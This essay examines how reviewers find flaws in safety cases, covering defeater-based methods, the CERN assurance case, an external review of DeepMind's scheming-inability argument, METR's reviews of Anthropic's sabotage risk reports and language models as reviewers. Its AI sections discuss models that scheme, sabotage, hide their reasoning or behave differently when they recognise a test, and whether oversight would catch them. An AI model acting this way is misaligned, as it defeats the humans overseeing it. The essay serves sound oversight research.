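A regulator also needs enough staff to raise objections. By Leveson's figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. Leveson added that few people could evaluate whatever argument a company might make, and she did not claim to be one of them.

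Another reply is that safety cases don't have to be written at the end of a project, when people are reluctant to hear that the design is wrong. Habli and colleagues reject the criticism that safety cases are always written that late, though they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Starting early lets developers respond to doubts by changing the design while changes are still cheap, but it also gives the author longer to become attached to the argument. SCSC warns that someone who has spent years on a safety case may dismiss a rising number of failures in service because they contradict the original analysis.

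SCSC proposes redefining a safety case to include arguments for both the "safe" and the "unsafe" characteristics of a system, in one document or two, like the prosecution and the defence in court. A separate argument that the system has not been shown to be safe is called a counter-case. Under this definition, a safety case that fails to establish its main claim would still be a success, because it gives people information they need. Leveson had proposed that certification should try to show that a system is unsafe, but SCSC thinks this could just replace a positive bias with a negative one.

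The guidance also recommends that colleagues ask "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?", and that people in meetings play devil's advocate. SCSC says that its sources on cognitive bias don't typically provide reliable ways to reduce it, and it does not present these habits as proven to work.

### Do people object better when asked to?

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested similar advice on supporters and opponents of the death penalty, giving them two studies with opposite findings about whether it deters murder. People given no special instructions became more convinced of what they already believed, and so did people told to be as objective and unbiased as possible. A third group was told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite, and their views did not become more extreme. A reviewer of M could similarly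 ask whether 40 tasks with these prompts would have seemed a fair test if M had passed them all.

Writing down an objection can help too. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1980 that people judged their chance of being right on general knowledge questions more realistically if they first wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong. Writing down a reason in favour of their answer did not have this effect.

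The evidence on devil's advocates is more mixed. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions after a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's plan than after hearing the expert alone. But in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed stimulated more and better ideas from the rest of the group than assigned devil's advocates did. An organisation might therefore do better to choose a reviewer who already doubts the claim than to ask someone who accepts it to argue against it.

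None of these experiments measured how many flaws people found in a long technical argument. They suggest that requiring reviewers to object works better when they must answer a specific question or write down a reason, and that a general instruction to keep an open mind may have no effect.

### Arguing by elimination

Some methods for assurance cases do require written objections. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, authors and reviewers search for objections, called defeaters, and have to deal with each one by answering it with further argument or evidence, changing the safety case, or openly accepting it as a remaining doubt. The goal is an indefeasible argument, meaning that people have considered what could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their decision. Nobody can be sure of having met this demanding standard, because there may be defeaters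 that no one has thought of.

Eliminative argumentation goes further by adding defeaters to the elements of a GSN diagram. An author gains confidence in a claim by eliminating these reasons to doubt it. Viger, Joyce and colleagues applied the method to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*. Magnets steer the collider's particle beams into a large graphite block when operators need to stop them. The argument about that block goes roughly like this.

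1. State the claim. The block will safely absorb beams from the collider.
2. Write down a reason why the claim might be false, starting with "unless". Here it is "unless a beam carries so much energy that the block exceeds its maximum safe temperature".
3. Work out what would remove the doubt. The block must be able to take the heat of a beam, and it must have time to cool after each one.
4. Write the rule that connects these points to the doubt, and look for exceptions to it. In this case, a block that can take the heat of one beam and always cools before the next will never get too hot.
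5. Attach the evidence. One item is a protocol that prevents an experiment from starting while the block may be too hot.
6. If nothing removes the doubt, leave it in the diagram as a residual risk.

For model M, the defeater "unless M has already broken into a network in ordinary use" challenges the claim that M can't break into networks. The defeater "unless the logs record successes as failures" challenges the evidence, and "unless the testers wrote poor prompts" challenges the weak step from low scores to inability. Unlike the plain tree, eliminative argumentation requires the author to look for a reason to doubt that step, but the author may still not consider that the prompts might have been poor.

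### Ten doubts at CERN

The top claim of Viger and colleagues' argument was that the collider's protection system prevents damage from stray beams. A single beam has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots and can wreck the machine if it strays. Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company specialising in assurance cases, and a doctoral student worked from public documents and took 91.9 working days to produce a diagram of 506 elements, 105 of them defeaters. The protection system cost roughly $200 million.

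The team sorted the defeaters by how well the documents dealt with them, and three senior CERN experts corrected the list.

| How the public documents treated the doubt | Defeaters |
|---|---|
| Described it and its solution precisely | 23 |
| Described it, with a less obvious solution | 57 |
| Addressed the risk without spelling out the doubt | 14 |
| Did not explore the scenario | 3 |
| Left the risk without a solution | 7 |
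| Not a real risk | 1 |

The CERN experts confirmed that the ten doubts in the fourth and fifth rows, which the documents did not detail, were relevant. The effort comes to about nine working days for each doubt that was new to the documentation. CERN may already have known about these doubts, though. The team had originally put 15 doubts in those two rows, and the experts could explain how CERN already dealt with five of them. Viger and colleagues don't report whether any of the other ten surprised the engineers or led to a change in the machine. (The paper gives the total of the first three rows as 95, but they add up to 94.)

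They calculate that the team's list had a precision of 1, because the experts confirmed all 102 defeaters the team had called relevant. They put recall, the share of relevant defeaters that the team had identified, at 102 out of 108, or 0.94. Of the other six, the team had wrongly called two irrelevant and written three as ordinary claims, and the experts added one. But this recall figure includes only defeaters that the team or the experts noticed. If both had missed another 20, recall would be 0.80. The overlap method used for Greenwell's two readers can't estimate how many remain, because the CERN experts could see the team's list.

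The study has no comparison group, and Viger and colleagues say that comparing assurance cases with other approaches was out of scope. Four people with the same experience might have found the same ten doubts, or more, if they had spent 92 days on an ordinary table of possible failures. The study also shows what people found while building an argument, not what a reviewer finds in a finished one. Viger and colleagues expect both scores to be lower for less mature systems, which would include most AI models.

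The best evidence that defeaters direct attention to useful places is that the team found six connections between branches, all underneath defeaters. Each member wrote the branch for one subsystem, and they met regularly, partly to look for such connections. For instance, the parts that absorb stray beams are safe only if the particles are packed at a normal density, which a different subsystem monitors, so a written doubt about one subsystem led people to look at another. The meetings also helped the team find these connections.

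### Defeater cards

A doubt is useful to a later reviewer only if someone records it properly. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that safety engineers often document these doubts, called defeaters, inconsistently and leave out why they accepted or dismissed them. They reviewed 46 papers, listed 16 things a good record should include, and grouped them under six questions on a card. A card for the weak step in the argument about M might contain the following.

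| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | M may have scored low because the testers wrote poor prompts |
| Who raised it? | An outside evaluator with experience of testing models |
| When did it come up? | While reviewing the logs, before release |
| Where does it apply? | The step from low scores to inability, for all 40 tasks |
| Why does it matter? | If it is true, the scores say little about what M can do |
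| How did the developer respond? | A second team is rewriting the prompts; unresolved until it reports |

The card also records the exchange between whoever raised a doubt and whoever answered it, even if the developer rejected the doubt. A reviewer could then see that the developer had considered an objection and judge the answer. This would have been useful on Nimrod, where the customer did not know how many hazards were still open. This benefit depends on the developer filling in the cards honestly, and Gohar and colleagues themselves worry that companies could use poorly documented defeaters to game an audit.

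They tried the cards on two systems to show that the format is workable, and left user studies to future work. Those studies should measure reading time as well as flaws found, because cards covering all 16 points for the 105 defeaters at CERN would have 1,680 entries. Excessive length was the first of the dozen faults that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases.

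## What have outside reviews of AI companies' safety arguments found?

A few outside teams have looked for objections to AI companies' safety arguments. The most detailed published example is an April 2026 review of a Google DeepMind argument, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times since October 2025. These reviews show what kinds of flaws occur in real arguments about AI and give some clues about how reviewers find them. They aren't experiments, though, because nobody planted flaws or gave a second team the same argument in a different layout.

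### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It deals with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Outside reviewers describe the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* as having two premises and a conclusion.

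1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, which is roughly a working knowledge of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The first premise relies partly on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage the company. The second premise relies on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. The model did badly on most of these tests.

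If H stands for severe harm, S for enough stealth and A for enough situational awareness, the argument has this form:

$$H \Rightarrow (S \text{ and } A), \qquad \text{not } S \text{ or not } A, \qquad \text{therefore not } H$$

This is valid, so any serious flaw has to lie in the premises or in what the words mean.

The "or" in the second premise makes the argument look stronger than its evidence warrants. Suppose a reviewer is 80 per cent sure that the model lacks enough stealth and 80 per cent sure that it lacks enough awareness. If the two judgments are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 96 per cent, but the chance that it lacks both is only 64 per cent. The higher figure applies only if severe harm requires both abilities. The reviewers doubted that it does, since someone could give the model the information it would otherwise need awareness to work out. They wanted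 DeepMind to show that the model lacks both.

DeepMind presented the argument in prose and as a tree diagram, and published a list of its own doubts. The reviewers called the argument unusually explicit compared with most public arguments about AI models, so they were testing a fairly good example of the format.

### What the reviewers found

The team had six members with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, and for some this was their first safety case. They worked about one day a week for three months. They began by studying CAE and Assurance 2.0, the method in which reviewers search for defeaters. About a week later, each member read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts, and the team then spent six weeks on structured work. Two members reviewed every element of the tree, taking one branch each, and then criticised each other's work. The team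 also mapped ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases.

One basic objection was that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper describes it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. Nobody can look for counterexamples without a threshold, so the reviewers set their own and counted harm as severe if one incident caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

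The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the argument was about the model alone or the model with the tools and memory that let it act as an agent. "Internal deployment" might mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The argument about model M raises the same doubt.

The prose and the diagram also state the conclusion slightly differently. DeepMind's prose usually limits it to severe harm through scheming, but the diagram's top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which would also cover harm without scheming. The reviewers understood the broader wording to be intentional. A diagram helps with this kind of flaw because its author has to choose one wording of the main claim, which reviewers can then compare with the text.

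The first premise rests on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph with the analogy. So they looked for counterexamples themselves, cases where people had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

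CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it, but Knight Capital is not, at least by the reviewers' own definition, because it lost less than half of their $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. A mistake that gets past ordinary controls is some evidence that a deliberate act could too, but DeepMind could answer both examples by limiting the claim to deliberate harm. The reviewers mention a closer case only in passing, the French bank Société Générale, which lost €4.9 billion in 2008 on a trader's unauthorised bets. The trader acted deliberately and the loss was well above the threshold, but the trader hid the bets, so the case doesn't clearly show that stealth is unnecessary.

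The reviewers also counted how many separate things the tests measured. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a setting to finish its task, and the other two each check something different, so there are about three distinct tests. The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it. The boxes in the tree don't show any of this.

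One of their objections would apply to almost any AI safety case. They say that engineers normally have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that nobody can do this just by testing a system from the outside. The arithmetic supports them. If each trial has a one in a billion chance of failure, the number of trials without a failure that would give 95 per cent confidence is

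$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1 - 10^{-9})} \approx 3 \text{ billion}$$

This is a strong reason not to rely on tests alone, but a reviewer could find the flaw without reading DeepMind's argument closely.

### Gaps in the work behind the argument

Safety engineers expect a safety case to come with records such as a hazard log and a target for acceptable risk. The reviewers had none of these because DeepMind had not published any. This fits the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases mostly defend finished systems. They point out that engineers don't consider an aircraft engine safe merely because it survived a bird-strike test. They warn that without earlier work on the design, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

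They also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their long use in other industries, but that this record is no reason to trust the result if researchers take the name and the diagrams without the methods behind them. This seems right, though the evidence behind the record is itself thin, as Habli (one of the three authors) has acknowledged elsewhere.

It's less clear how many of these gaps are flaws in DeepMind's argument. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision, but they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it as research. If it was only research, a missing hazard log is expected, and some of their objections are closer to false alarms.

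Feakins and colleagues would probably be wary of the DeepMind reviewers' counter-cases too, because they object to a similar proposal to review a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Their reasons are that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases and that the British defence ministry considered and rejected them. But the ministry's decision doesn't show whether writing a counter-case helps a reviewer find flaws, and the DeepMind reviewers thought it did.

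### What did the structured steps add?

At the end of the project, the team went back to the doubts its members had written down after their first reading. According to an appendix to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, many of the points the team later developed through structured work had been "immediately evident", at least once the team pooled everyone's notes. The members could also see from the start that the safety case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, model testing and safety engineering had noticed more.

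The reviewers say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case on those first grounds and asked for the missing information before doing any more work. So six people reading separately seem to have found much of what mattered before the formal procedure began. This fits the study by Greenwell and colleagues, in which two readers mostly found different flaws.

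But the first reading doesn't show what people find without any method. The team had just studied CAE and Assurance 2.0, so its members knew what a complete safety case should contain and could notice what was missing. Their training may explain what they found, though experience may have mattered more. They also had DeepMind's diagram in front of them. Layout, procedure and training all changed together, and there was no second team to compare with.

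Four significant points from the first reading never got much further in the structured work:

- DeepMind argued about whether the model could scheme, and not about whether it would be inclined to.
- DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part.
- A model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind called this an inability argument, but it depends on human oversight, which would make it an argument about control.

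The last of these may be the most important objection. An inability argument should hold wherever anyone uses the model. If the argument depends on Google's oversight, it fails for a customer with different oversight or none. The team says it might have developed these points with more time. A list of steps affects how people spend their time, even if it doesn't normally prevent them from pursuing a good idea, and here it led the team away from a point it had already noticed.

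The structured work turned vague doubts into specific objections. Reviewers had to look up CrowdStrike's losses, compare the 11 tests with one another and read the papers that DeepMind cited. One of those papers supports the idea that situational awareness matters for deception, but also describes alignment failures that don't require it. A company can dismiss a general doubt more easily than a finding like that. But it's quite possible that six people who spent the same weeks checking the evidence without a formal method would have found the same things.

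The step-by-step check of the tree produced 20 defeaters. The reviewers mark ten as doubts that DeepMind had already published. An eleventh is that DeepMind chose a pass mark arbitrarily, and DeepMind had itself described its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". So the check added about nine doubts that the company hadn't already admitted to. It also showed where each doubt applies in the argument, which might help DeepMind answer them.

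Weighing the evidence formally was the least successful step. Two team members considered the likelihood ratio of the test results for each claim, as in Bayes' rule. In the main text they used labels from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation" instead of numbers, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but the outputs "were not directly useful".

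That verdict is a little harsh. The reviewers concluded that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does badly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in real use. They precisely identified the same weak step as in the argument about model M, though they could have done so without a scale.

The reviewers say that the structured method enabled them to find important concerns. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, so he was partly judging his own work. Their paper is good evidence that the method is usable and that a determined team can find real problems in a public safety case, but weak evidence that the team found those problems because of the structure.

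### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has looked at Anthropic's arguments repeatedly, with different access each time, so its reviews are more informative about where flaws come from.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025 as practice for future obligations, together with an internal review and one by METR. The report covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It is mostly prose, but Anthropic organised it around nine "risk pathways" and three general claims, including that the model is unreliable at very complex tasks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), each pathway has a list of mitigating factors and an estimate of each factor's strength.

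METR then made its own structure by putting 16 claims in tables and rating each one for the information provided, the rigour of the reasoning and whether METR agreed. One of its complaints was that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence mattered most, or which results would change the conclusion if they turned out to be wrong. A tree of claims would partly show this, though it too can leave out how much the conclusion depends on each branch.

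These are the three METR reviews that list their issues in full.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic's argument | Nine pathways, three general claims | Eight pathways, four general claims | A section on automated research, resting mainly on a staff survey |
| METR on the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
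| METR on the argument | Strong enough overall | Several parts weak | Inadequate |
| Issues in an earlier version | 6 significant, 17 minor | 8 significant, 15 minor | 5 significant, 4 minor |
| Issues after Anthropic's changes | 3 significant, 9 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

For March, the figures after the changes come from subtracting the issues METR says it dropped. For May, they assume changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

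METR found some of these flaws just by reading closely. One general claim in the 2025 report was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly accepted this claim but objected that Anthropic also applied it to reasoning that might be simple, such as recognising that a situation is a test. The meaning of "ability" shifts in the same way in the argument about M.

Other flaws came out only because METR asked questions. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions it wanted to rely on. Some were about whether the model's written reasoning was a fair guide to what it was doing. Anthropic at first said that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Rearranging the report could not have exposed this mistake,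 because Anthropic apparently did not know about it. The checklist would work with a report in any layout.

METR also wanted to check the accuracy of Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had interviewed one by the time it published, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

### One survey, reviewed twice

A survey of 16 Anthropic staff is the clearest example of what access adds. Anthropic used it as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and reported that none of the 16 thought it could within three months. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR pointed out that five of them had first answered differently. Three had said it was likely, and two had said it was already possible. METR wrote that all five changed their answers after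 Anthropic followed up with them, and worried that the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

By May, Anthropic had given METR the survey questions and more details of the follow-up. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's reviewers had therefore repeated Anthropic's error two months earlier, although they were experienced, already suspicious of the survey and in regular contact with Anthropic.

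The survey questions had problems that a summary of the results would not reveal. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 people could have put the chance at 40 per cent and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The heading of one table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a reassuring answer.

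In the same review, METR found a weak inference that could be spotted without special access. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. But AI could speed up progress enormously by doing all the engineering and experiments while people kept choosing the direction. A diagram might make this kind of mismatch between a claim and its support easier to spot.

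Omissions are usually hard to see, but METR also caught one by comparing documents. The 2025 report had listed conditions under which its conclusion would still apply to later models. One was that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. METR noticed in March that the new report no longer included this condition. If companies kept the same list of conditions in each report and had to explain every deletion, reviewers could make this check in minutes.

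### When the reviewer already agrees with the conclusion

In May, METR rejected Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low but accepted the conclusion. It wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

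Relying on outside evidence is reasonable, but it affects how METR grades flaws. METR calls an issue "critical" if it would make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. If METR already believes the conclusion for other reasons, hardly any flaw in the argument can be critical, however bad it is. METR says that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have classed some issues as critical. A reader who looks only at the grades could easily think the argument was stronger than it was.

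A simple remedy would be for reviewers to first grade each step as though they had no other evidence, and then say separately whether they believe the conclusion and why. METR comes close to this by rating rigour and agreement in separate columns, but it defines the worst grade for rigour partly in terms of agreement.

A reviewer can also avoid the company's framing by making its own assessment instead of starting from the company's argument. METR did this in its report on February and March 2026, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This approach makes METR less likely to adopt a company's assumptions, but it also means that nobody is checking the argument on which the company bases its decisions.

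### Do companies act on what reviewers find?

Anthropic does change its reports in response to reviews. In 2026, METR sent it a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two of its eight significant issues and six of its 15 minor ones. Two of the minor issues were claims that Anthropic had given no clear reason for. Most of the remaining significant issues would have needed new evidence that nobody could have produced in six days, such as a study of whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The missing condition about other developers is not among the issues METR dropped, although Anthropic could have restored it with one sentence.

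The 2025 figures probably understate how much Anthropic fixed. Some of the 12 issues in the final review were new, and Anthropic had dealt with other issues that METR raised only in conversation or in other messages. METR had proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' written reasoning, and was encouraged that Anthropic suggested steps toward this for later models.

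None of these reviews seems to have delayed or changed a release. Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR published its review in March, and METR had no reason to ask for a delay because it agreed that the risk was low. The review of DeepMind's safety case came out in April 2026, about a year after the safety case. DeepMind clarified the main claim for the reviewers at the start and could comment on a draft of the review, but the reviewers don't report any change to the argument.

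The review of Anthropic's August 2026 report is a better test because the disagreement could have had consequences. But METR's view that the July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold came out only on 5 November, nearly four months after the report's cut-off date of 15 July. An early warning loses much of its value in that time, especially when AI is advancing quickly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an external review of the report, but according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Trust had not done so.

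METR can now see more than it could in earlier reviews, but the public can check less. Anthropic could veto publication of the March and May reviews, though METR was free to say that it was doing them, so a veto would have been noticeable. Anthropic never used the veto, and its redactions changed the wording of one minor issue. In describing the terms for November, METR mentions a right to redact but no veto, which is the change it had been hoping for. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

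METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't tell whether METR chose the right one, so they have to trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR has less reason to want a reassuring answer, but the redactions also make it hard for a second reviewer to find what METR missed, the way METR found what had been missed with the survey.

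### Does the person who decides understand the argument?

A review is of little use if the person who approves a release doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this is a growing problem. Writing a good safety case used to be evidence that somebody understood the system, but companies are now in more of a hurry, and AI can produce a coherent argument that no person has thought through.

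One proposal is for decision-makers to write a statement of what they understand, which others can then challenge. The statement covers the system, the safety argument, the decision and why this was the right decision to be considering. Decision-makers should be able to reason through each of these, explain it, predict how it would change if the facts changed, challenge it and say how to revise it. They also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, a chief executive may not need to know how a test works internally, but does need to know what would follow if its result were wrong.

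Four people tried this over 12 weeks with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They imagined a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work next to people, deciding whether to let an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 write its software. They found that RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's safety case, an obvious starting point, because it had unresolved defeaters and assumed Google's own oversight. Its threshold for harm, which the earlier reviewers had put at $1 billion, was also 100 times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. The four concluded that the supposed inability argument was arguably a control argument. The earlier reviewers had noticed this on their first reading but left it undeveloped, and it became hard to ignore once somebody tried to use the argument for a different company.

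The team also compared its own safety case with British guidance on the risk from human insiders and found several dangers it had left out. The missing condition in the METR example also came to light through a second document. One of the more useful questions for a reviewer may be what a similar argument includes that this one doesn't, and asking it doesn't require a diagram.

When team members prepared the statements of understanding, they had to admit that they still didn't grasp parts of the argument they had helped to build. Barrett and colleagues take this as a sign that the exercise works. That's plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of people judging a method they were helping to develop, and the company was fictional. Barrett and colleagues also devised tests of understanding for decision-makers but have not yet tried them on anyone. One type would check how a decision-maker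 deals with a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical flaw. This is close to a seeded-flaw experiment, and if companies ran it with several people and mixed in some sound arguments, they would learn how well their own decision-makers can judge a safety case.

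## Can AI systems help human reviewers find flaws?

A person reviewing an AI-written safety argument could ask another AI system to look for flaws in it, mainly to save time. According to *LLMs as Judges*, a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, which a language model can read far faster than a person.

It isn't clear that a structured format matters more to an AI reviewer. A company's choice of layout may even matter less than before, because a model can turn prose into a tree of claims. But the model's tree is only a guess at the argument, so an author can dismiss an objection to one of its steps by saying "we never argued that". That is harder to do when the author drew the tree. The labels in an author's tree also help the human reviewer, because an objection to "goal G3" shows exactly where to look. No published experiment seems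 to have given a model the same argument as prose and as a tree and compared the flaws it found.

### How a model reviews an assurance case

Models usually receive a GSN diagram as text. For *LLMs as Judges*, researchers used structured prose in which every goal, strategy and piece of evidence keeps its label. Their prompt explained GSN, supplied the case and named one of four review criteria from the GSN standard:

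- comprehension, meaning that the links from the evidence to the main goal are clear
- well-formedness, meaning that the structure has no errors such as circular arguments or duplicate labels
- expressive sufficiency, meaning that the wording is complete and unambiguous
- criticism and defeat, meaning that the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion

The model then graded the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (full of errors) and suggested improvements. Some prompts also set out the review step by step, and some added a sample case with a human-written review.

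For the argument about model M, the input might include these lines.

- G2: M lacks the ability to break into a network without human help.
- S2: Low test scores show that the model lacks the ability.
- G4: M completed three of the 40 tasks.
- Sn2: The test logs.

Under the last criterion, a good answer would name S2 and point out that the testers may have withheld tools that real users have. A poor answer would call Sn2 vague because the model hasn't seen the logs. Models in the study tended to complain this way about documents the researchers hadn't given them.

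### Four models and 960 reviews

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published cases, which covered a car's lane management, part of Baidu's self-driving software, a pump for pain medication and a messaging server. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria, with three kinds of prompt and five repeats, for a total of 960 reviews.

The models' average grades were similar, ranging from 2.5 to 3.75, but the models hardly agreed on individual grades. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

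One of the researchers rated all the models' reviews, following guidelines agreed with a senior colleague. The researchers had no agreed list of flaws in these cases, so they couldn't calculate what share of them the models found, and they didn't compare the models' reviews with human reviews of the same cases. The average usefulness ratings below are for prompts that included steps and a sample review, on a scale from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful).

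| | Comprehension | Well-formedness | Expressive sufficiency | Criticism and defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.15 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 3.75 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 3.55 |

Three of the models were most useful for checking the structure, where reviewers need them least. A short conventional program could find every duplicate label, while the models reliably found only about half. The ratings were middling for criticising the argument itself, which is where reviewers most need help.

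The pump's safety case used the label G3 for two different goals. The goal about too much medication had no support, but the goal about too little did. Gemini reported that both lacked support, which was true only of the first. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the Baidu case. It reported that the same test logs were used to support one claim about design and another about operation, and might not cover both.

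All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so these ratings say little about current models.

### Doubts written by AI

Other researchers have asked models to write the reasons for doubt, called defeaters, that some assurance methods require. In *CoDefeater* (2024), GPT-3.5 fully matched over half of the defeaters that people had already identified and missed fewer than 15 per cent. It also suggested five new ones, but it was weak on implicit assumptions, which a reviewer of the prose argument about M would most need to notice.

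In *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, Khakzad Shahandashti (2024) of York University in Toronto tested GPT-4 Turbo with 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, the notation that adds defeaters to a diagram. The model did very well. It was then asked to write defeaters for published arguments, which were scored partly on how closely their wording matched the original defeaters.

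In a NASA assessment, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) concluded that studies of using language models for assurance arguments "have not demonstrated efficacy". They found 14 works on the subject, only eight of which described any test of whether the idea worked. They pointed out that the answers to quizzes about notation are in online manuals, and that researchers had published the sample arguments before the models' training ended, so a model could score well by repeating its training data. They also suggested that researchers compare language models with a cheaper alternative, giving people a checklist of common defeaters.

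Part of this criticism is out of date. Graydon and Lehman expected language models to copy patterns from their training data and struggle with unusual cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has since used about 10,000 AI agents to produce a machine-verified resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Models that can do that are not just repeating examples. But no tool comparable to a proof checker can confirm that a doubt about M's test scores is a good one.

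The closest evidence from 2026 about planted flaws is Litvak's test on psychology papers. Of the 100 errors, 93 were caught by at least one AI reviewer, whereas individual medical reviewers typically catch a quarter to a third of planted errors. This comparison favors the AI reviewers because it pools their results, and the papers were different. The test still suggests that current models could find many flaws that a human reviewer would miss.

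Finding real flaws is only half the job, because someone also has to sort them from the false alarms. In 2024, Viger, Murphy and colleagues used a language model to write 171 defeaters for two large cases. One was for a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other was the CERN argument that had taken a team 92 working days to build. The cases' developers confirmed 25 per cent of the defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. That's a good return on cheap text, but a reviewer would have to read four doubts to get one that the developers accepted. (The developers were judging criticism of their own work, so they may have been too strict, and an unconfirmed doubt isn't necessarily wrong.)

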